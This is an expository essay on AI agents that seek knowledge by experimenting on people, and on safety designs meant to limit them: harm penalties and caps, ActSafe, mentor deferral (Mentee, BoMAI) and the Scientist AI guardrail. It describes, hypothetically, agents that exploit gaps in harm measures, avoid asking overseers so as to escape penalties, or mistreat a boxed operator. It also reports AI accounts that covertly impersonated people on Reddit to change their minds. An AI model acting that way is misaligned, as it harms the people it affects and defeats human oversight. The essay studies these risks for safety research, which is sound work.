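Kramer, Guillory and Hancock's *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014) tested whether moods spread from person to person online. Earlier researchers had found in 20 years of records that people in the same social network tend to share moods. But friends also share experiences, so researchers couldn't tell from the records whether one person's mood caused another's. So for one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 users saw. Some users had part of their friends' positive posts hidden, others had part of the negative ones hidden, and comparison groups had posts hidden at random.

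When Facebook showed people fewer positive posts, they used about one fewer positive word per thousand and slightly more negative ones. When it hid negative posts, the opposite happened. The effects were at most a fiftieth of the normal variation between people. By the usual statistical standards, an experimenter needs about 80,000 people to detect an effect that small. If mood responds in proportion to what people read, a manipulation ten times as strong would need only about 800, so an experimenter with too few subjects could compensate by upsetting them more.

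Nobody asked the users individually for their consent. Kramer and his co-authors argued that users had consented when they accepted Facebook's data policy. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, replied that the data collection may not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent, though Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the federal rules. *The Ethics of Online Controlled Experiments (A/B Testing)* says that research institutions must have their experiments on people reviewed, while companies that test two versions of a product on their customers needn't meet the same standards.

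There is a case for such tests. Meyer (2015) argues that people suffer from an "A/B illusion", in which they object to an experiment comparing A with B but accept someone imposing A on everyone untested. Running the experiment can be the more ethical choice, even without consent. Facebook's ordinary selection of posts might also have been making people unhappy, and nobody would have known without a test. But Meyer's argument is strongest when a company might sincerely have chosen either A or B for its users. A knowledge-seeking agent would also test options that nobody would choose for anyone, as long as it couldn't predict their effects.

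*Exploring or Exploiting* (Bird, Barocas and colleagues, 2016) examined systems that run such experiments by themselves. A navigation app, for instance, can find out how fast a side road is by sending some drivers down it, and software can decide which drivers and how often. The paper warned that developers were already trying out these techniques on a massive scale, that the systems could affect transport and healthcare, and that some common safeguards might not work on them. Microsoft's project page *The Rise of Autonomous Experimentation* (2016) adds that there had been very little public debate about any of this. Most such software is milder than a knowledge-seeker in one respect, because it explores to achieve some other goal. The navigation app is looking for the fastest road, so it stops sending drivers down a road that turns out to be slow.

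Human researchers also sometimes decide that knowledge is worth breaking rules for. Over about four months, a group from the University of Zurich had AI systems argue with members of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The Decoder reports that the AI accounts posted 1,783 comments and that users credited them with changing their minds 137 times. Reddit's top lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

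*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (Retraction Watch, 2025) reports that some of the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers said that telling people about the AI would have made the study unfeasible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. They did check every comment for harm before posting it, which a pure knowledge-seeker would have no reason to do. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, arguing that the risks were minimal and the insights important. It later told 404 Media that the results would not be published.

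OpenAI had used a downloaded copy of the same forum to test how persuasive its models were, which the moderators cited as a way to do such research without experimenting on people. They told Retraction Watch they were happy to help researchers who asked first. They could not accept that the Zurich group had manipulated members instead of "simply observing data". A knowledge-seeking agent would choose between an intervention like this and passive observation based only on what it would learn from each.

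### AI systems that run their own studies

AI systems now design and run experiments on people. *AI4Research* (2025), a survey of AI in scientific research, describes an online trial in which AI recruited 1,193 people, randomly assigned them to groups, delivered the treatments and collected the data.

*Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that went from a research question to a finished paper in an average of 17 hours, at a cost of about $114 plus about $4,500 to pay the participants. It designed a study of visual memory and mental rotation, and 288 people took part online. An ethics committee had approved the available tasks, and two experimenters oversaw the data collection. A person also checked the study and launched it. Wehr and colleagues say this step was "not technically necessary", because the system could have launched the study itself.

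By the following year a system was doing so. In *AUTO-PSYCH*, Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) had AI agents study why some sequences of coin tosses look more random than others. The agents wrote theories as small programs, then proposed 100 to 300 questions, each asking which of two sequences looked more random. They picked the questions with the highest expected information gain, recruited people to answer them, and used the answers to revise the theories. In three separate runs, each with three rounds of 40 people, the system found a theory that fitted the answers better than its initial theories did, though only slightly in one run. Collecting the answers took less than an hour per round.

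AUTO-PSYCH uses the information-seeking agent's formula to choose questions for human subjects. Its experiments were harmless because the available options were limited. Every question was about coin tosses, the agents had to follow a strict template, the software added a consent form automatically, and Stanford's ethics board had approved the experiments. The formula itself would have ranked a distressing question first if the theories had disagreed most about how people would answer it.

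These safeguards exist because university researchers and a cautious company put them there. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 usually requires developers to get informed consent before testing certain high-risk AI systems on people in real-world conditions. But that rule is about testing products and wasn't written for an AI system that comes up with its own question and looks for people to answer it.

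### Simulated people

An agent that could simulate people well enough might not experiment on real ones. It could give two identical copies of a simulated person different treatments, compare the outcomes, and then start again with a different dose. No trial on real people can show how the same patient would have responded if given the other treatment instead.

Current simulations aren't good enough to replace human participants. *AI4Research* reports that when researchers had GPT-4 play the participants in 154 classic experiments, it reproduced 76 per cent of the main effects but also gave many unexpected significant results. As in Alexander's scenario, the agent would still need to check its simulations against some real people, though fewer as the simulations improved.

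But a good enough simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this possibility "mind crime" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagines an AI that creates vast numbers of conscious simulations to study human psychology and destroys them once they are no longer useful. The harm would take place inside a computer, where people might not notice it.

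Whether this could happen depends on what consciousness is. Many philosophers think consciousness depends on how a mind works and not on what it is made of. David Chalmers asks what would happen if surgeons replaced someone's neurons one at a time with chips that did exactly the same job. The person would still behave normally and say that everything felt the same, so it would be strange if their experience had faded. If this view is right, a simulation that reproduced a brain in enough detail would feel pain when the brain would.

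Others disagree. John Searle argued that a computer simulation of a mind needn't have experiences, just as a simulation of a storm doesn't make anyone wet. Integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the physical structure of a system, implies that an ordinary computer would feel almost nothing whatever program it ran.

The simulation's level of detail also matters. The agent can predict how many people will buy umbrellas without simulating shoppers who can feel the rain. But if it wants to know what a new kind of grief or a rare brain injury would do to someone, a crude model probably won't be enough. A simulation that could replace a real subject may have to be the kind most likely to suffer.

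Those who take mind crime seriously also worry about how many simulations an agent could run. If there is only a 1 per cent chance that a certain kind of simulation can suffer, and the agent runs a billion painful ones, the expected number of victims is 10 million, compared with a few hundred deaths in the trial of 1,000 patients. Sceptics answer that nobody knows how to estimate that 1 per cent, and that it would be a mistake to let real patients die because of a guess.

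## Limits that have to be added from outside

Prystawski and colleagues kept AUTO-PSYCH harmless by letting it ask only about coin tosses. An agent meant to study more than coin tosses needs a less restrictive limit. The most direct method is to make avoiding harm part of its goal.

### A price on harm

Let $\mathrm{IG}(\pi)$ be what a plan $\pi$ teaches the agent and $H(\pi)$ the harm it does. A designer can have the agent maximise

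$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{IG}(\pi)]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[H(\pi)]$$

where $\lambda$ is the price of harm in bits. If a drastic and a mild experiment leave the agent equally able to learn later, it chooses the drastic one only when

$$\lambda<\frac{I_{\text{drastic}}-I_{\text{mild}}}{H_{\text{drastic}}-H_{\text{mild}}}$$

Suppose the drastic experiment kills one person on average and the mild one harms nobody.

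| Case | Mild experiment | Drastic experiment | Price needed to prevent the drastic one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both teach nearly the same | 2.9 bits | 3 bits | 0.1 bits per death |
| The mild one gives part of the answer | 1 bit | 3 bits | 2 bits per death |
| Only the drastic one gives an answer | 0 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits per death |
| Only the drastic one gives an answer, and it opens up a new field | 0 bits | 500 bits | 500 bits per death |

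A penalty of 1 bit per death is enough in the first case but not in the others. Many of a patient agent's choices will resemble the first case, since it can often repeat a mild experiment until it has learned nearly as much as it would from a drastic one. The last case is harder because the designer has to set the penalty before anyone knows how much there is to learn.

One answer is to set a very high penalty for each death. If the agent's prior has an entropy of a million bits, the agent can't learn more than that on average from any plan. With a penalty of a million bits per death, its best plan can cause at most one expected death over its whole life, because any deadlier plan would score worse than doing nothing and harming no one. This guarantee is strong, but it depends on the agent estimating harm correctly, and the penalty makes the agent extremely timid. A one-in-a-thousand risk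 of a death would carry a penalty of 1,000 bits, so the agent would refuse to run most trials of new drugs.

A different way of counting costs removes the price altogether. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes an ideal rule for settling a fixed set of hypotheses $\mathcal{H}$ at the lowest expected cost:

$$V(\mathcal{H})=\min_e\Big[c(e)+\sum_o P(o\mid e,\mathcal{H})\,V(\mathcal{H}_{e,o})\Big]$$

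Here $c(e)$ is the cost of experiment $e$, and $\mathcal{H}_{e,o}$ is the set of hypotheses that remain after it gives outcome $o$. The value is zero once the agent no longer needs to tell the remaining hypotheses apart. Suppose costs measure harm, a drastic test costs 10 and always settles the question, and a gentle test costs 1 and settles it half the time. Trying the gentle test first costs $1+0.5\times10=6$ on average, so the agent does that.

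Unlike a pure knowledge-seeker, this agent stops when it has its answer, but it can't give up before then. If only the drastic test can settle the question, the agent runs it however harmful it is, since multiplying every penalty by a thousand doesn't change which plan has the lowest penalty. The paper recommends a broader calculation that weighs the scientific importance of the result against safety, environmental risk, time and scarce materials, so that the agent can decide an answer isn't worth having.

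A rule of always starting with the mildest test isn't reliably safe either. If each mild test did 1 unit of harm and had only a 1 per cent chance of settling the question, an agent that repeated it until it got an answer would do 100 units of harm on average, ten times the drastic test's 10.

### A cap on harm

The designer can instead have the agent maximise information subject to a limit on expected harm, $\mathbb{E}[H(\pi)]\le d$. Setting this limit doesn't require guessing how many bits the agent could gain. A limit of 0.01 expected deaths rules out an experiment that would certainly kill someone, whether it yields 3 bits or 500.

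However, unless the designer also penalizes harm below the limit, the agent will cause as much harm as the limit allows if that yields even another 0.0001 bits. A limit on expected harm also permits tiny risks of enormous disasters. An experiment with a one in 800 billion chance of killing all eight billion people has an expected death toll of 0.01. A designer who finds that unacceptable needs a separate limit on the probability of catastrophe.

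### Who says what counts as harm

Both methods need a measure of harm, which people have to supply because the agent's curiosity can't. Any gap in the measure matters more than it would for a less thorough agent. If it counts deaths but not pain, the agent will prefer painful experiments to deadly ones that teach slightly less. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to writing laws without loopholes. It says that formally stating the difference between right and wrong appears impossible without listing every possible case.

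The designer also has to decide which harms to penalize the agent for. If the penalty covers only harm that the agent's interventions cause, the agent can withhold a cure, as the doctors at Tuskegee did, without being penalized. If it covers all the harm in the world, the agent has a reason to stop people from driving, smoking and climbing mountains.

An agent may also be unsure what is harmful. Suppose it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that fish feel pain, and an experiment on fish carries a penalty of 100 bits if they do. The average penalty is 10 bits, so the agent would run the experiment to learn 11 bits. If it instead assumed the worst plausible case, it would need to learn more than 100 bits. Assuming the worst case is safer, but it rules out every action if the agent considers enough far-fetched theories of harm.

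The agent's curiosity can also give it a reason to ask people whether an experiment is harmful. Suppose an experiment would teach it 3 bits and is equally likely to be harmless or to do harm that carries a penalty of 10 bits. The expected value of running it is $3-5=-2$ bits, so without more information the agent leaves it alone. If the agent can first get a reliable answer about the harm, it expects to gain 1.5 bits, because half the time it will learn that the experiment is harmless and run it, gaining 3 bits.

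This works only if harm is a fact that people can tell the agent about. If the designer defines harm as whatever people have told the agent to avoid, the experiment carries no penalty until someone objects. The agent then expects to gain all 3 bits if it doesn't ask, and asking can only reduce that gain.

### Exploring inside a safe set

Robotics researchers have built and tested an information-seeking algorithm with an added limit. *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems* (Sukhija, Treven and colleagues, 2023) introduced an earlier version without one, called OPAX, which learns how a machine responds to every command it might receive. The researchers call OPAX "cost-agnostic" because it aims only to learn and ignores whether a movement is useful or damaging.

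OPAX keeps a prediction of what each command will do in each state, with an estimate $s$ of how far off the prediction might be. It then plans a whole run through the states where it has most to learn, scoring each step by

$$\tfrac12\log_2\left(1+\frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

for every quantity it measures, where $\sigma$ is the size of the random noise. This is the formula for a single pull on the spring. A state where the possible error is three times the noise is worth 1.66 bits, and one where it is a tenth of the noise is worth 0.007. Since OPAX doesn't yet know where its commands will lead, it plans as if the most informative of the plausible outcomes will happen.

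Sukhija and colleagues prove that OPAX's uncertainty falls to zero for a broad class of machines, assuming that the machine responds smoothly to small changes, the noise follows a bell curve and the error estimates are reliable. OPAX is designed to learn about every state that some policy could reach during a run, including the bottom of the stairs if the machine is a robot beside a staircase.

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) adds a limit. Its algorithm is given a penalty for each state and action in advance, for example 1 for every collision, and has to keep the expected total for each run below $d$. How the machine will respond is uncertain, so a policy's expected total is uncertain too. The algorithm therefore uses the highest total predicted by any model that still fits its data.

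ActSafe uses optimistic estimates of what the agent will learn and pessimistic estimates of the harm it will do. Suppose the limit is one expected collision, and three plausible models predict 0.2, 0.5 and 1.3 collisions on a new route. The average of 0.67 is under the limit, but ActSafe rejects the route because the third prediction is over it. The agent instead drives similar routes that stay within the limit under all three models. If the results refute the third model, the new route becomes available.

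As and colleagues prove that, with a probability as high as the designer chooses, the expected cost stays within the limit in every run, including the first. Like the proof for OPAX, theirs assumes smooth responses and bell-curve noise. It also assumes that at least one policy is safe from the start, because otherwise the algorithm would have nothing safe to try. They also give a number of runs that is enough to find a nearly optimal policy among those the algorithm can safely reach, but this number grows at least 64-fold when the length of a run doubles.

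As and colleagues compared the two algorithms in simulation on balancing tasks such as swinging up a pendulum. Over ten runs of exploration, ActSafe never broke the safety limits. OPAX did, and so did a version of ActSafe that used its average prediction instead of its worst-case one. Because of its caution, ActSafe scored somewhat lower when it later had to use what it had learned.

As and colleagues then moved to robots that see through a camera and learn with neural networks, where the theorem no longer strictly applies. ActSafe broke the limits much less than earlier methods, and on three tasks where rewards were hard to find, it exceeded the limit only once. But each robot first had a warm-up of 200,000 steps during which nobody penalised unsafe behaviour. As and colleagues say that a network with random initial settings can't be safe without some prior knowledge, and suggest that a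 real robot could gather its first data under supervision. Supervision is reasonable for a small wheeled robot, but an agent whose first mistakes could kill people would need another source of warm-up data.

The theorem also limits each run separately. A thousand runs, each limited to 0.01 expected injuries, could add up to ten expected injuries. And every run starts from the same state, so the mathematics leaves out damage that lasts from one run to the next. A designer who wanted to protect the last members of a species would have to count the full, permanent loss in the run in which it happened.

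A simpler alternative is a safety filter, which changes dangerous actions just before the agent carries them out. Engineers can add one to almost any existing agent. But As and colleagues point out that the agent may then explore very badly, because it plans without taking the filter into account. ActSafe plans within the limits from the start, but it never learns what lies beyond them, so it can't answer a question that requires a drastic experiment.

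### Leaving the exploring to a mentor

ActSafe needs someone to specify how dangerous every state is. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee for cases where nobody can do that but someone knows how to behave safely. They proposed it in response to their theorem about thorough explorers ending up destroyed or incapacitated.

Most of the time, Mentee does whatever it currently believes will earn the most reward. It never explores by itself. To explore, it hands control to a mentor, who might be a person or an older system that people trust, and learns from what happens. The mentor must be careful about the dangers that matter but needn't be good at earning reward. Cohen and colleagues suggest a pilot for flying and a surgeon for surgery.

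Mentee has hypotheses about the environment and about how the mentor chooses actions, and counts what it would learn about both. At each step its chance of deferring to the mentor is

$$\beta=\sum_{m\ge1}\;\sum_{k=0}^{\min(m-1,\,t)}\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\,\min\Big\{1,\frac{\eta}{m}V_{m,k}\Big\}$$

where $V_{m,k}$ is the information that Mentee expected, $k$ steps ago, to gain from $m$ steps of mentoring, and $\eta$ sets how readily it defers. The fractions add up to 1, and half of the total weight falls on $m=1$, a single step. If Mentee steadily expects to learn 0.5 bits per step from the mentor and $\eta$ is 0.1, it defers about 5 per cent of the time. The formula includes recent values so that when a long period of mentoring looks worthwhile, there is always some chance of completing it.

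Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of Mentee deferring to its mentor falls to zero over time, because Mentee, like BayesExp and Inq, has only a finite amount to learn. They also prove that Mentee's prospects eventually become at least as good as they would be if the mentor were in charge, because Mentee comes to predict accurately what the mentor's behaviour would earn and so would notice if it was doing worse. Both guarantees require that Mentee's hypotheses include the true environment and the way the mentor actually behaves, and that Mentee does not look further and further ahead as it ages.

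The researchers tested Mentee on the ten-by-ten grid where three other exploring agents had fallen into traps. Its mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the other three agents and more than the mentor, and it deferred to the mentor in only about 7 per cent of its steps. The result shows that a careful but unskilled mentor can be enough in a small world, although the researchers chose one that never made a fatal mistake.

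A mentor who watches the agent and forbids dangerous actions would interrupt it less, and Cohen and colleagues agree that this is better when the mentor can recognise the danger. But if an agent proposes a long, strange and deadly sequence of actions, a person may not see the danger. That person may never carry out such a sequence themselves because it wouldn't occur to them, so letting the mentor choose the actions during exploration protects against it.

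The mentor doesn't protect Mentee when Mentee acts on its own. Cohen and colleagues warn that Mentee isn't safe overall, because it may generalise badly and destroy itself while pursuing reward. A pure knowledge-seeker would have a more basic problem, because all its actions are exploration and it would have to hand every one to the mentor. Mentee uses information gain only to decide when to ask for help, not to choose experiments, so it learns only what the mentor's behaviour and its own search for reward happen to reveal.

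An earlier design, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), takes the same approach further. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) describe it in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. A human mentor takes over for whole episodes, with a probability proportional to the expected information gain and capped at 1. The expected sum of the squares of these probabilities is finite, so the mentor is needed less and less. BoMAI also comes to earn at least as much reward as the mentor.

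BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, and the episode ends when the operator leaves. It maximizes reward only in the current episode, so it gains nothing by influencing the world outside. A knowledge-seeker that counted only what it learned before the door opened would have no reason to influence it either. But it could learn more from the operator than from anything else in the room, and its short horizon would give it little reason to treat the operator well.

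### Separating knowing from acting

All these agents still act to get something. Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators want to build a system, called Scientist AI, that understands the world without pursuing goals. One part would propose theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to estimate probabilities. Developers would train it on a fixed dataset, so it couldn't improve its training score by changing the world.

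Such a system could still help to plan experiments. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a separate generator that proposes experiments, giving higher probability to those expected to be more informative. To train it, the developers repeatedly draw a candidate experiment, a theory that might be true and an outcome that theory predicts. A neural network learns from these imagined results how informative each kind of experiment would be. People then carry out or simulate the proposed experiments, and the new data start the next round.

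Proposing experiments at random can give people milder options than always choosing the most informative one. Suppose a drastic experiment would yield 3 bits of information and a mild one 2.9. A maximiser would always pick the drastic one, but if the generator proposed each experiment with probability proportional to its information, the mild one would come up 49 per cent of the time. People would then usually have it to choose from after a few proposals.

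The Scientist AI also acts as what its designers call a guardrail, checking each proposal for danger before people see it. It considers many plausible readings of a safety rule, rather than a single definition of harm, and rejects the proposal if the probability of violating at least one of them is too high. This is a cautious way to handle uncertainty about harm, and the threshold keeps far-fetched readings from blocking every proposal.

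The threshold also limits what anyone can learn about a disaster by risking it. Suppose each theory predicts with certainty whether an experiment would cause an explosion. Running the experiment gives the most information about this, 1 bit, when the chance of an explosion is 50 per cent. If the guardrail rejects any experiment with a chance above 1 per cent, those it allows can give at most 0.08 bits about whether they would cause an explosion, though they may provide other information. The guardrail therefore blocks the experiments that would best resolve serious doubts about safety, so people have to resolve those doubts in less dangerous ways.

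The check depends on the theories behind it, so the experiment passes if none of them predicts the explosion. This is a particular problem for new kinds of experiment, such as pouring a new compound into a lake, because past data may contain little evidence about their dangers.

Bengio's organisation LawZero is now developing the system. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that informative experiments can be harmful, but reply that their system neither runs experiments nor aims to gain new knowledge. If two theories fit the data equally well, it averages their predictions and doesn't try to find out which is right. In the example of the sealed box with a button, it would give the red light a 50 per cent chance of coming on, whereas an information-seeking agent with the same beliefs would open the box.

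In this design, the desire for knowledge comes from people, who also decide which experiments to run. That removes the agent's own motive for harm, but AUTO-PSYCH shows how easily developers can automate the rest of the process. Someone could similarly connect a Scientist AI to a laboratory so that the experiments it proposes run automatically. The combined system would behave much like a knowledge-seeking agent, even if the part that estimates probabilities had no goals.

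Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, leave the safety of such combined systems outside their argument. They address whether training could accidentally produce a predictor that works towards harm. To do so, it would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way over many questions, and they argue that very few possible predictors do this. Their theorem has the form

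$$P(\text{dangerous predictor})\le C\times R$$

where $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones at any given level of training error, and $C$ is the most that training could multiply this share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. But nobody has measured either number for a real system. The case that $C$ is small rests mainly on a rule that training must never reward a prediction for its effects on the world.

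A predictor can affect the world even if it has no goal of doing so, because people act on its answers. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can make it fail. The LawZero researchers propose asking what would happen if the system gave a certain answer, without training the system on the real consequences of its answers. When several forecasts would each come true if given, separate software that people can inspect chooses between them.

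A harder objection is that a network might contain information that it does not express in words. Bengio and colleagues require it to explain its estimates through statements that people can check, and to give consistent probabilities for them. They admit that this only partly solves the problem, since some of the information may have no verbal form. Their guarantee also excludes honest mistakes and deliberate misuse, and they do not yet have a complete method for separating facts in the training data from claims that people have made, which is an essential step. Fornasiere and colleagues expect that access will need regulation. A person who wanted knowledge whatever the harm could ask the system for the most informative experiment, ignore its warnings and run the experiment themselves.
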